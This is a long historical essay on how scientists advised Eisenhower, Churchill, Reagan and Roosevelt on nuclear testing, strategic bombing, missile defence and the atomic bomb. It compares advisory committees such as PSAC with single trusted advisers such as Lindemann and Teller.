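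Scientists at the weapons laboratories knew of problems that Eisenhower had not accounted for in his prediction. Herbert York of Livermore calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The versions planned for testing in 1958 weighed six tons or more, far too much for the missiles then on order. Even a bomb with no fission would release fast neutrons, which make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. Designers considered absorbing the neutrons in boron, but they would first have to slow the neutrons with a hydrogen-rich plastic, and doing so produced radioactive carbon.

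Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and ran the weapons programme, attended the meeting but may not have arranged it. A former chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy told Strauss beforehand that the physicists planned to see the president. Eisenhower later recalled receiving them at the Joint Committee's request, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

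Other evidence shows more clearly that Strauss acted as a gatekeeper. He ignored a warning from Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory, that cleaner bombs would inevitably be less powerful. In August 1957 Eisenhower declined to decide about the next test series or the disarmament talks until he had heard Strauss's view, and summoned him to the White House the same afternoon. The source is Strauss's own *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957), but it describes a telephone call from the president's son, which Strauss seems unlikely to have invented.

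### The committee moves into the White House

Eisenhower had heard an important part of the case for a test ban well before Teller and Lawrence, who opposed one, came to see him. He heard it from I. I. Rabi, a physicist he had befriended while president of Columbia University, who chaired the Science Advisory Committee, PSAC's predecessor. In August 1956 Eisenhower told Strauss that the country could accept a test ban, because Rabi had said that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) for 29 March records that the whole committee met Eisenhower that day.

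Eisenhower listened to the committee much more closely after the launch of Sputnik in October. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, describes an hour-long meeting on 15 October at which Rabi urged Eisenhower to appoint a science adviser. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added that the adviser would need a committee to support him. Eisenhower gave Killian the job on 7 November.

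On 29 October, Rabi and Strauss argued in front of the president. Rabi's committee believed that the warhead for the coming Soviet missile would have the same flaw as early American ones. A 100-kiloton explosion several miles away, at more than 100,000 feet, would set the warhead off early and with little force. The committee wanted to build a missile defence that exploited this, and to study whether to stop testing before the Soviets discovered the flaw. Rabi argued that more tests would improve American weapons but also let the Soviets catch up, and said it had been a great mistake for Eisenhower to accept the views of Teller and Lawrence. Strauss questioned the study's assumptions and objected that the Soviets could always "steal our secrets".

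Eisenhower thought that stopping nuclear tests would be a sudden reversal, hard to explain to the public and allies. He told his advisers to bring the rival scientists together and see whether they could agree. He also asked whether the groups respected one another, and Rabi would say only that they had known each other for twenty years or more. Killian's new office could carry out the president's instruction, which an occasional visitor could hardly have done.

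According to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, PSAC's eighteen members served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days each month. They supervised specialist panels of several hundred scientists, and the adviser had a full-time staff of about a dozen. The committee's main task was to give the president independent advice that could offset the "sometimes self-serving" recommendations of government agencies. Simmons recounts that Killian and his successor, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, could see Eisenhower easily and routinely attended National Security Council meetings.

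The members also had access to military secrets. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) drew up a classified list of 37 major actions from its first eighteen months, on subjects from missile fuel to submarine detection. Usually, a panel of four to ten people wrote a report, the full committee discussed it, and Killian took it to the president, the Secretary of Defense or the National Security Council.

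### What the panels reported about a test ban

In January 1958 a five-member panel reported that the government needed to know what the United States would lose by stopping all tests, what the Soviet Union would lose, and whether anyone could verify that testing had stopped. The visitors of June 1957 had concentrated on the American losses. The National Security Council heard the panel's findings on 6 January, and Eisenhower ordered a study.

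Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist and PSAC member, chaired the study group. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists the others, who came from the AEC, the CIA, the Defense Department, the Air Force and the weapons laboratories, so both Strauss's agency and the visitors' own university laboratory took part. The group kept to the technical questions and made no recommendations, but the Defense Department's Herbert Loper dissented strongly. When Bethe presented the report to the National Security Council in the spring, only Dulles asked questions, and most of the others listened in "stony silence", as Bethe later remembered it.

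PSAC then spent three days discussing the report at an air base in Puerto Rico. It favoured stopping tests in principle, with one dissenting vote. The committee concluded that a ban would leave the United States technically ahead for at least several years, and that the country would lose this lead if testing continued. It advised seeking an agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack, a series of Pacific tests planned for that summer. Bethe later said that the members had ruled out an earlier halt because the AEC and the Pentagon would never accept one, so the committee's technical advice included a guess about what its opponents would accept.

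Detection proved harder than the committee's members had hoped. In July and August 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed on a system for monitoring a test ban. James Fisk of PSAC led the American delegation, which included Lawrence, whose willingness to accept a ban surprised Bethe. Seismic data from underground tests later that year showed that the experts' conclusions about underground explosions needed substantial revision. PSAC announced this through the White House on 5 January 1959.

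Killian set up two new panels, one to improve seismic detection and one to study tests at high altitude and in space. By March they had concluded that hiding large tests would be very expensive. PSAC passed this on but did not try to judge how much the expense should matter for a treaty.

Both channels had therefore given Eisenhower an optimistic technical claim. PSAC withdrew the official side's claim within five months, after an Air Force office had analysed the new data. Critics of the clean bomb had to make their case from outside. In July 1957 more than 50 scientists at Los Alamos wrote to Eisenhower that reducing the risk of war mattered more than improving the weapons, but even they did not say the bomb would fail.

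### Why Eisenhower changed his mind

In autumn 1957 Eisenhower still held that the United States could not stop testing unless weapons production was limited and inspections guarded against surprise attack. By August 1958 he was discussing with Killian and Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, when to announce a suspension, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. The suspension was to last a year, while negotiators worked on a treaty.

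Rigden, a biographer of Rabi, thinks that by early 1958 Killian and PSAC had more influence on Eisenhower than Strauss did. Two papers about Strauss support this only in part. In August 1957 Eisenhower would not settle matters he had discussed with Dulles until he had heard from Strauss. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) records that in June 1958 Eisenhower approved Strauss's new test plans on condition that Dulles agreed. Strauss had clearly lost influence, but at least some of it went to Dulles, the Secretary of State, rather than to the scientists.

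Dulles had diplomatic reasons to want a ban. At the same January meeting that took up the panel's findings, he told the National Security Council that the United States was facing heavy criticism at the United Nations over fallout. Albert Schweitzer, the Japanese government, the World Council of Churches and British unions with more than eight million members had called for an end to testing. Eisenhower told reporters on 9 April 1958 that he was considering an immediate halt. PSAC was still meeting in Puerto Rico that day, so its conclusion cannot have prompted his statement, though Bethe's report may well have.

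Eisenhower probably wanted a test ban already, but the committee gave him grounds to act when the AEC and the Defense Department objected. Both agencies were still opposed in 1959, when he overruled them to extend the testing suspension by two months, as Time reported. Kistiakowsky told him that suspending tests had become a matter of political rather than technical judgment, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. This was useful to hear from a scientist because the visitors of 1957 had presented the technical case for testing as a reason not to stop.

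Eisenhower never got the test ban treaty he wanted, as attention moved away from it after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. Simmons credits the work of Bethe's group with Eisenhower's 1959 proposal to confine tests underground, which became the basis of the treaty that Kennedy's government signed in 1963.

### Raising a subject without a crisis

PSAC did much of its early work at the request of the president or his officials, but it could also start its own. In March 1959 its chairman encouraged the National Academy of Sciences to update its studies of the biological effects of radiation. The same month, PSAC recommended a sustained research programme on arms control, which then had no permanent office in the government. Simmons says White House scientists were also the first to recommend what became the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

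The same freedom could produce new dangers. Nicholas Christofilos, an engineer at Livermore, proposed using nuclear explosions to fill the earth's magnetic field with electrons for military purposes. PSAC suggested a study, which 25 scientists carried out in February 1958. That summer the United States exploded nuclear weapons at high altitude to test the idea. Christofilos accepted that a full-scale version would probably make space travel impossible.

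Under Kennedy and Johnson, PSAC turned to the environment. It took up pesticides only after the popular author Rachel Carson had published a book about them. During Johnson's presidency it produced long-range studies of environmental quality, the oceans and the world's food supply. Simmons calls the period's studies "remarkably" predictive but says they had no great influence on policy.

Part of the reason was that the committee still needed a patron to get anything done. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, could sometimes move a project forward when a senior aide such as Joseph Califano supported it, but these were usually small projects that cost nothing. In 1958, by contrast, Eisenhower wanted PSAC's advice. When it recommended better access to scientific publications that year, he told the National Science Foundation to take charge of the problem. This request also cost far less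 than cleaning up the environment.

### A narrow circle

One of Simmons's sources called the early PSAC, with its wartime friendships, "an old boy network". Its membership widened slowly. According to AIP's membership list, Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, joined in 1968, and the sociologist James Coleman joined in 1971.

David Beckler, who ran the committee's staff, thought this narrowness had been an advantage. Rigden quotes his view that the original PSAC was "an unusually effective team", whereas people came to see the broader one as a collection of individual experts. This is plausible for missiles and bombs, which the members understood well. But a close group also depends heavily on who is in it. *Brotherhood of the Bomb* suggests that the missile defence Rabi proposed in October 1957 would probably never have come up if Teller had not left a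 related committee under Bethe that summer because of illness.

Critics also accused PSAC of lobbying for scientists. In December 1957 Eisenhower asked for a review of a proposed particle accelerator. A joint panel of PSAC and the AEC's scientific advisers eventually recommended building a new one at Stanford, and he approved it. Hornig later tried to protect basic research from cuts during the Vietnam War, which convinced Johnson's staff that he was working for the scientific community rather than the president. When Nixon's White House asked for projects with quick benefits in 1971, the science advisers mostly suggested spending more on existing projects.

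Eisenhower disagreed with the critics. A few months before he died, he told Killian that, unlike most groups he had dealt with in Washington, the scientists seemed to have come "to help the country and not to help themselves". Killian, who published the remark, was hardly neutral, but PSAC's record offers some support for it. One panel reported that nobody could yet build a nuclear-powered aircraft that met the Air Force's requirements. Another recommended ending the Jupiter missile programme because the similar Thor would do. But neither project was in basic science, where the members' own universities stood to gain.

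## What happens when a leader relies on one trusted scientist?

Eisenhower heard Rabi and Strauss argue in front of him and could ask a committee to check their claims. Winston Churchill and Ronald Reagan each made major decisions about weapons with much less checking of this kind. In 1942 Frederick Lindemann, the scientist Churchill trusted most, gave him an estimate of the damage bombers could do to German cities. The estimate turned out to be about ten times too high. In 1983 Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles before most of the government's experts knew about it. Edward Teller had promoted the idea for years.

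### Lindemann, Tizard and radar

The best-known account of Lindemann's influence comes from C. P. Snow, a novelist and former scientist who lectured on it at Harvard in 1960 and published the lectures as *Science and Government*. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960) reports Snow's account that Lindemann and Henry Tizard both left research for politics after the First World War. Tizard joined the civil service, and in 1934 the government put him in charge of a committee on air defence. Lindemann relied on his social connections and his friendship with Churchill, who was then out of office and attacking the government in Parliament.

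Tizard and Lindemann clashed in 1935, after the government allowed Churchill and Lindemann to examine the committee's secret work. Tizard wanted to build Britain's air defences around radar. Lindemann favoured other devices, including bombs dropped on enemy aircraft. His opponents outnumbered and overruled him, according to *Salesmen in Power* (1961), The Spectator's review of Snow's book. In 1936 two committee members, including the physicist Patrick Blackett, resigned because they could no longer work with Lindemann, and the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without him.

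When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, he brought Lindemann into the government. Tizard held the more senior post but did not have the same access to Churchill. Lindemann had lost the argument in a committee, but now he had to convince only Churchill. Snow called Lindemann's position an example of "court politics", which he defined as "attempts to exert power through a man who possesses a concentration of power" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). He distinguished this from committee politics, in which members of roughly equal standing argue until one view prevails, and from hierarchical politics, in which people work through a chain of command.

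### The 1942 bombing minute

By 1941 Lindemann had good reason to doubt what the Royal Air Force said about its bombing. He asked his assistant David Bensusan-Butt to compare 633 photographs of targets with the crews' claims. Bensusan-Butt found that bombers were missing their targets on a huge scale. In February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on whole urban areas, which were easier to hit.

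In a minute of 30 March 1942, Lindemann estimated how many Germans a bombing campaign could make homeless. He judged from German raids on British towns that one ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless. A new bomber would survive for about 14 missions and carry three tons on each, so it would drop roughly 40 tons and destroy the homes of 4,000 to 8,000 people. Britain expected to produce 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on built-up areas, 20 to 40 million people would lose their homes, and only 22 million lived in the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Lindemann thought destruction on this scale would break German morale.

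Tizard calculated that the estimate was five times too high, and Blackett, working separately, calculated that it was six times too high. Blackett traced most of the error to Lindemann's assumption that every new aircraft would drop all the bombs it would ever carry before the period ended, even if it left the factory in the final month. *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (The Harvard Crimson, 1960) reports that the strategic bombing survey concluded after the war that the estimate had been ten times too high, so even the critics had been too optimistic about the bombing. Tizard later argued that the campaign had taken more manpower from Britain than from Germany. Snow said that the minority view in 1942 was "not only defeated, but squashed".

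### Was Snow fair to Lindemann?

Snow admired Tizard, and the BBC's *Beware of experts* describes Tizard as the hero of Snow's story and Lindemann as the villain. Lindemann's defenders objected soon after Snow's book appeared. One was R. V. Jones, who had studied under Lindemann and worked on scientific intelligence during the war. The University of East Anglia's *CSA. Correspondence with and concerning C.P. Snow* lists a series of articles Jones wrote in response.

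Bomber Command had orders to attack cities about six weeks before Lindemann wrote his minute, so the minute cannot have started the policy. It did help the case for bombing while the government was debating how to use its resources. Historians can therefore blame Lindemann for a bad estimate that supported area bombing, but not for the whole campaign.

Lindemann was also right on several important questions. He ordered the study that exposed the failures of British bombing, and he supported the atomic bomb when many others thought it impractical. In June 1940 Jones worked out that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets. Lindemann took the evidence to Churchill, while Tizard doubted it, and Jones proved correct.

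These successes make Snow's portrayal of Lindemann as a villain less convincing, but they also help explain the danger Snow described. Churchill could not have checked the bombing figures himself, and Lindemann's record gave him good reason to trust them. In the radar dispute, Lindemann's mistakes did little damage because other committee members could vote against him. In 1942 Tizard and Blackett could correct his arithmetic but had no power to make Churchill choose their answer over Lindemann's.

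### Teller and the High Frontier Panel

Reagan knew Teller long before he became president. In 1967, as governor of California, he visited Teller at Livermore, where Teller told him that lasers and similar weapons might one day stop a nuclear attack. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Reagan was very taken with the briefing.

In 1981 Teller joined a private group called the High Frontier Panel. Its leaders were Karl Bendetsen, an industrialist, and Daniel Graham, a retired Army general who had directed the Defense Intelligence Agency. Wealthy supporters of Reagan, including Joseph Coors and Jaquelin Hume, also belonged. *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989), written by the official historian of the programme Reagan later created, uses Bendetsen's papers to reconstruct what the group did. Members agreed to work in secret, partly so that they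 would not "tip off potential naysayers in and out of government".

Bendetsen, Coors and Hume met Reagan on 8 January 1982 for slightly longer than the scheduled 15 minutes. In a short memorandum, Bendetsen warned that the Soviet Union was about to deploy powerful directed-energy weapons in space, which it never did. He asked Reagan to appoint a task force to choose defensive systems and manage the work outside normal departmental channels, as Roosevelt had done with the Manhattan Project. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012) reports two presentations to Reagan, but Baucom found evidence of only one.

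The members disagreed about what to build. Graham wanted hundreds of satellites that would use existing technology to ram Soviet missiles. Teller wanted more money for a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Graham considered the laser useless because it could not defend itself without destroying itself, and Teller thought Graham was far too optimistic about another part of his plan, satellites that would generate solar power. Bendetsen kept the recommendations general to avoid the dispute, so Reagan would not have learned from them that the advocates doubted one another's designs.

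In January 1982 the science adviser, George Keyworth, a physicist from Los Alamos, provided a useful check. He attended the meeting, and Bendetsen left it believing that Keyworth liked the proposals. Three days later Keyworth told other White House staff that the proposals involved some very difficult technical problems and advised moving slowly. A few months earlier, he had publicly dismissed claims that lasers could soon shoot down missiles as "unsound speculation". Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported space-based lasers, had urged the White House to fire him.

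Teller saw Reagan again on 14 September 1982. William Clark, the national security adviser, attended as a devil's advocate and asked sceptical questions that tended to undercut Teller's presentation, according to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*.

### From a lunch to a speech in nine weeks

Teller may have influenced the decision most directly through Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy. Watkins was worried that Congress kept rejecting plans to base a new missile, the MX, and that Catholic bishops were questioning the morality of nuclear deterrence. On 20 January 1983 he had lunch with several senior advisers, including Teller. He asked whether the national laboratories could make missile defence feasible within twenty years, and later recalled that Teller replied, "Unquestionably."

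Watkins had already heard secret briefings that broadly agreed with Teller, but the lunch helped him decide what to recommend. On 2 February he consulted members of his Executive Panel, an official committee of outside advisers. They supported using missile defence to offset the vulnerability of American missiles, but warned that building it would be as hard as the Apollo programme and advised caution. Three days later the other Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted his short briefing as their common position.

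The chiefs presented it to Reagan on 11 February. Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy, had encouraged Watkins to get the chiefs to agree, and he stressed the proposal's importance during the meeting. Reagan asked each chief whether he supported it, and each said yes. They were all endorsing the same briefing, though to Reagan it must have sounded like strong independent support. The most technically confident person behind the briefing was not in the room.

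Reagan wanted to move quickly, and McFarlane and a few colleagues prepared the announcement in secret. Gil Rye, an Air Force colonel on the National Security Council staff, later wrote in SpaceNews that Reagan feared a leak and political pressure from inside and outside the administration. White House insiders told the Los Angeles Times (*Scientists Scramble*, 1985) that Reagan avoided the normal channels because he expected the government's own experts to reject the idea. The newspaper also reported that nobody had asked the Joint Chiefs for advice on the speech, which is misleading at best because the chiefs had proposed the new policy themselves.

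Keyworth and Rye both recalled that Keyworth learned of the plan on 19 March, four days before the speech, but McFarlane remembered telling him on 22 March. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had attended the February meeting, but he and George Shultz, the secretary of state, saw the plan for the speech only in March. Rye recalled that most of their objections concerned process, such as whether to tell allies in advance. Baucom records more serious objections. Brent Scowcroft, who chaired a presidential commission on the MX, thought a defence would be very difficult to develop, and State Department officials worried about relations with allies.

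On 23 March Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and announced a long-term research programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Richard DeLauer, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that people who knew the technology could not support that goal. About ten weeks after the speech, Reagan appointed three expert panels to study whether the goal was achievable.

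### What the White House Science Council had found

Keyworth later denied that Reagan had acted without technical advice. In *Policy, Politics and Science in The White House*, Keyworth (2006) said that recent secret studies by the White House Science Council, his own committee of outside advisers, had shown a dramatic change in defensive technologies. Reagan asked him for a "go/no-go opinion" on whether the project was feasible, and Keyworth called this the most terrifying decision he had ever faced.

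Other accounts of the council's work are less clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls its recommendations "lukewarm". Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reports that a task force Keyworth had appointed told Reagan in early 1983 that the idea seemed technically feasible. But Teller was on the task force, so its opinion was hardly an independent check on his.

Baucom's interview with Keyworth offers a way to reconcile these reports. When McFarlane told him about the plan, Keyworth was "dumbfounded", but then described the council's findings on correcting the atmosphere's distortion of laser beams. These findings were real progress on one part of the problem, but a complete defence would also have to detect thousands of objects, survive an attack and work the first time. The council probably gave Keyworth grounds for more research, but not for confidence that the whole system would work.

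Keyworth was not supposed to show the draft to anyone, but he discussed it with Solomon Buchsbaum, who chaired the council, and Victor Reis, a member of his staff. Reis opposed missile defence and later resigned over it. Keyworth then had second thoughts and told McFarlane, who talked to him for half an hour. Keyworth said he never had doubts after that.

### Was it Reagan's idea?

GBH (1989) quotes Keyworth as saying that SDI was "thoroughly created and invented in Ronald Reagan's own mind and experience". Keyworth had some motive to say this, because Shultz criticised Reagan in his memoir for relying too heavily on Keyworth's advice. But other evidence supports him. During his 1976 presidential campaign, Reagan attacked mutual assured destruction, the policy of preventing nuclear war by threatening overwhelming retaliation. In 1979 he visited the military's air defence headquarters and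 was astonished to learn how little protection the country had against missiles. Weinberger, who had worked for Reagan in California, remembered him regularly talking about missile defence there.

Teller also failed to get the programme he wanted. Reagan's speech did not endorse any particular weapon, and a month later the White House indicated that the new defences would be non-nuclear, which would exclude Teller's laser. This suggests that Teller did not control Reagan's policy.

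Reagan already disliked relying on retaliation, as many people did, so he did not need Teller to give him the goal of replacing it. The physicist Sidney Drell said in GBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that every new president wishes for something better than deterrence, but that Reagan announced his vision before thinking seriously with a scientist about the physical realities. Teller had been telling Reagan since 1967 that technology might provide something better, and he told Watkins the same in January 1983. He probably helped make the goal seem achievable, which is more than encouragement. McFarlane's political worries and the chiefs' support seem to have mattered more to the timing.

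### The X-ray laser letters

Teller's favourite weapon was an X-ray laser. Scientists at Livermore planned to surround a nuclear bomb with rods that would turn part of its energy into narrow beams of X-rays in the instant before the explosion destroyed the rods. The beams, aimed from space, might hit many missiles at once. The first design was called Excalibur, and a much brighter version, Super-Excalibur, existed mainly as theory.

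Roy Woodruff directed Livermore's work on nuclear weapon design, including the laser. He accused Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood of making "overly optimistic and technically incorrect" claims to senior officials. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, investigated and published its findings in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

| Date | Claim | Woodruff's response |
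|---|---|---|
| December 1983 | Teller tells Keyworth that test results are in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser is ready for engineering. | Drafts a letter saying that it is not ready for engineering, but does not send it. He sends a memorandum in January and meets Keyworth in February. |
| December 1984 | Teller tells the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that one laser the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. | Drafts a letter calling this "Not impossible, but very unlikely", but does not send it. He briefs Nitze for two hours in February. |
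| December 1984 | Teller tells McFarlane that Super-Excalibur might be possible in principle, with considerable luck. | Sends no letter and has no meeting with McFarlane. |
| April 1985 | Wood briefs William Casey, the head of the CIA, partly from test results that later prove incorrect. | Tries to see Casey but cannot get a meeting. |

Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, had told Woodruff he would prefer that Woodruff not send the first two letters. Batzel argued that Keyworth, as a physicist, would know Teller was a "technical optimist", and that Teller's letter to Nitze broke no laws of physics and contained many qualifications. He also objected to Woodruff discussing the laboratory's budget with Nitze. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985.

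The GAO's findings did not fully support Woodruff. He and other managers had made many claims similar to Teller's through the laboratory's official channels. In his January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth, Woodruff wrote that two of the three measurements Teller had cited were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The GAO also interviewed scientists who knew the programme, and they did not generally agree on whether Teller's statements were accurate.

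However, the GAO compared Teller's statements with his laboratory's official ones without checking whether those were correct, so it showed only that he was not much more optimistic than the laboratory. GAO (1986) had already described the laser as a research programme with many unresolved issues. George Miller, who succeeded Woodruff, told the GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still wasn't. Batzel testified to Congress in 1986 that no data supported Teller's claim about the desk-sized weapon, although he later added that none refuted it. Representative Pete Stark wanted the GAO to retract its later report, but it declined, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

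John Foster, who reviewed the dispute for the Department of Energy, reported that the officials who had received the claims did not feel misled. This is weak reassurance, because McFarlane had heard from Teller but not from Woodruff and so had little to compare the claims with. Foster was also an awkward choice of reviewer, because he had once directed Livermore and had supported the new policy when McFarlane consulted him before Reagan's speech.

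### The price of speed

Relying on a trusted scientist saved time. Reagan gave his speech forty days after the chiefs' meeting, and Time magazine judged that the normal review by government departments would have slowed the plan or stopped it. Lindemann could likewise turn a complicated question into a short calculation that Churchill could use at once. Such speed can be valuable when a leader faces an urgent threat or departments that are defending old habits. Churchill, for example, would have gained nothing by waiting for Tizard to accept that the German radio beams existed.

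A leader who cannot check a technical answer has to judge the person giving it. Lindemann and Teller were distinguished, confident and easy to understand, and both had been right before about important things. But they would have sounded much the same whether their advice was good or bad, so none of this helps to tell which it was. Both episodes are famous largely because of what went wrong, so they cannot show how often a trusted scientist misleads a leader. They do show that the error can be simple, since Blackett found the main flaw in Lindemann's estimate by asking when the bombs would fall.

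Keyworth's experience suggests how much time matters. In 1981 Reagan asked him whether stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, really worked. Keyworth began to answer, then realised that, unlike with colleagues at Los Alamos, he would have no chance to revise his best guess. He postponed his answer and studied the technology for several months. Less than two years later, he had four days to work on a much harder question and was told not to show the draft to anyone.

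## Why do leaders set aside warnings that have reached them?

In 1944 Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that the atomic bomb would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union unless they approached Stalin early. Less than a month after Bohr saw Roosevelt, the two leaders turned down what they took to be his proposal and ordered enquiries into his activities. Official advisers could be treated just as badly. In 1969 almost every member of the President's Science Advisory Committee opposed the missile defence that Richard Nixon had decided to build. The administration asked them to keep their views confidential, and in 1973 it abolished the committee.

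### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr, a Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how large the bomb project had become. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, later explained Bohr's thinking in lectures that The New York Review of Books published. Bohr expected the wartime alliance to break down and other countries to build their own bombs. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk to Stalin before the bomb was finished. The Americans would offer to share the scientific and industrial benefits, and every country would have to be open about work that could threaten the others. Bohr wrote in March 1945 that the offer would look like coercion if the Americans waited until they were far ahead.

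Bohr had well-placed contacts. John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's uranium project, supported him. In Washington, the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944 and returned with an encouraging message for Bohr to take to London.

Churchill kept Bohr waiting for five weeks and then gave him half an hour on 16 May 1944, according to a blog essay by johnw, *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*. DeGroot (2013), in *Politics or physics?*, puts the meeting in late May, but Bohr's follow-up letter is dated 22 May, which supports the earlier date. Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell) had not prepared Churchill for the meeting, and the two men bickered while Bohr hardly spoke. DeGroot reports that Churchill resented a scientist lecturing him on international affairs and asked, "What is he talking about, politics or physics?" In *Bohr Letter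 to Churchill* (1944), Bohr described the success of the American project and tried again to explain how it would affect relations between countries, but Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

Churchill had background knowledge of atomic weapons. He had written about them as early as 1927, and Graham Farmelo argues in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* that no other leader was better prepared for them.

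Roosevelt was much friendlier. He met Bohr for an hour and a half on 26 August, according to Bohr's son Aage, who was there, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. In mid-September, Churchill visited Roosevelt at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and both men initialled a short memorandum. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* encloses the official text, which rejects a "suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* includes a further clause calling for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

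Oppenheimer thought Bohr had been completely misunderstood. Bohr had proposed approaching Stalin privately and making a public announcement only after the two sides had agreed on something. His long, indirect sentences probably made him harder to understand, but the people around Roosevelt had also got the idea wrong. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records a White House meeting on 22 September between Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt and Cherwell. Bush's understanding was close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. He believed that Bohr wanted to reveal the bomb immediately, use it to threaten Germany, and let Britain and the United States keep the peace by controlling it.

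Roosevelt was mainly worried about security. He asked whether anyone trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter could have known about the project. The conversation also touched on a Russian invitation to Moscow, which Bohr had declined. Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr's usefulness, and the next day Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, agreed that there was little danger of Bohr giving away its more secret parts. But Bohr never spoke to Roosevelt again, and he tried without success to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War.

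Roosevelt had not consulted his official advisers on this subject either. Bush and James Conant had just sent Stimson a memorandum on controlling the bomb after the war, and Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia. He could not say so on 22 September because Cherwell was in the room. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained that Roosevelt had discussed postwar policy with Churchill without first asking the people who had studied it, and concluded that they should insist on giving their advice "even if it is not called for". After Roosevelt died, Stimson had to ask the British for a copy of the Hyde Park agreement because the responsible American officials had no authenticated text.

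### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

In March 1945, Einstein gave Leo Szilard his last letter to Roosevelt. Germany was nearly beaten by then, and Szilard wanted to know what purpose the bomb now served. He thought using it on Japan might start an arms race with Russia. Szilard recalled that, because of secrecy, he could not discuss this with anyone between the heads of the project and the president. Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for 8 May, but the president died before then.

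Szilard knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Harry Truman. He reasoned that the atomic bomb project was so large that it must employ somebody from Kansas City, near Truman's home. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary, Matthew Connelly, read the whole memorandum and said he had been suspicious at first because the request had come through Kansas City. He then sent Szilard and two colleagues to see James Byrnes in South Carolina.

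Byrnes was about to become Secretary of State and was Truman's personal representative on the committee considering how to use the bomb, so Szilard had reached one of the few people who could have changed the decision. But Byrnes held no office at the time, and Szilard could not understand why Truman had chosen him.

Szilard warned Byrnes that Russia might soon have a bomb. Byrnes replied that, according to General Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard explained that a country that large almost certainly had low-grade ore, which would be good enough. Byrnes also expected Congress to ask what the country had gained from a $2 billion project. He thought Russia might be more manageable if American military power impressed it, and he reminded Szilard that Russian troops had occupied Hungary, Szilard's home country. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that a bomb would make Russia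 easier to deal with.

This account comes from an oral memoir Szilard recorded years later, and he is unlikely to have meant it to flatter Byrnes. But Byrnes's own recollections are consistent with it. In a television programme reported in NZPA-Reuter's *War-time Ally Mistrusted*, he recalled that he had always had in mind the importance of ending the war in the Pacific "before the Russians came in". The two men largely agreed on the facts about Russian behaviour but disagreed about how the bomb would affect it, so a better briefing on uranium ore would probably not have persuaded Byrnes. Szilard later conceded one of Byrnes's points, accepting that if the bomb had stayed secret, the government would have felt no pressure to form a policy on it and so would not have formed one.

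When Szilard returned to Chicago, he learned that Groves had accused him of a serious security breach for giving Byrnes a secret document.

### The Franck Report

Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, tried to calm the dispute by giving the scientists an official outlet. He appointed a committee of seven, including Szilard, under the physicist James Franck. In *The Franck Report* (11 June 1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the United States first revealed the bomb. They estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. If Japan then refused to surrender, the United States could still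 use the bomb, provided the United Nations and American public opinion agreed.

The report also addressed readers who considered international control hopeless. It argued that, in that case, the United States should delay revealing the bomb for as long as possible, because the country was about to learn how to produce nuclear explosives in much larger quantities. Both arguments led to the same advice, which made the report harder to dismiss as idealism.

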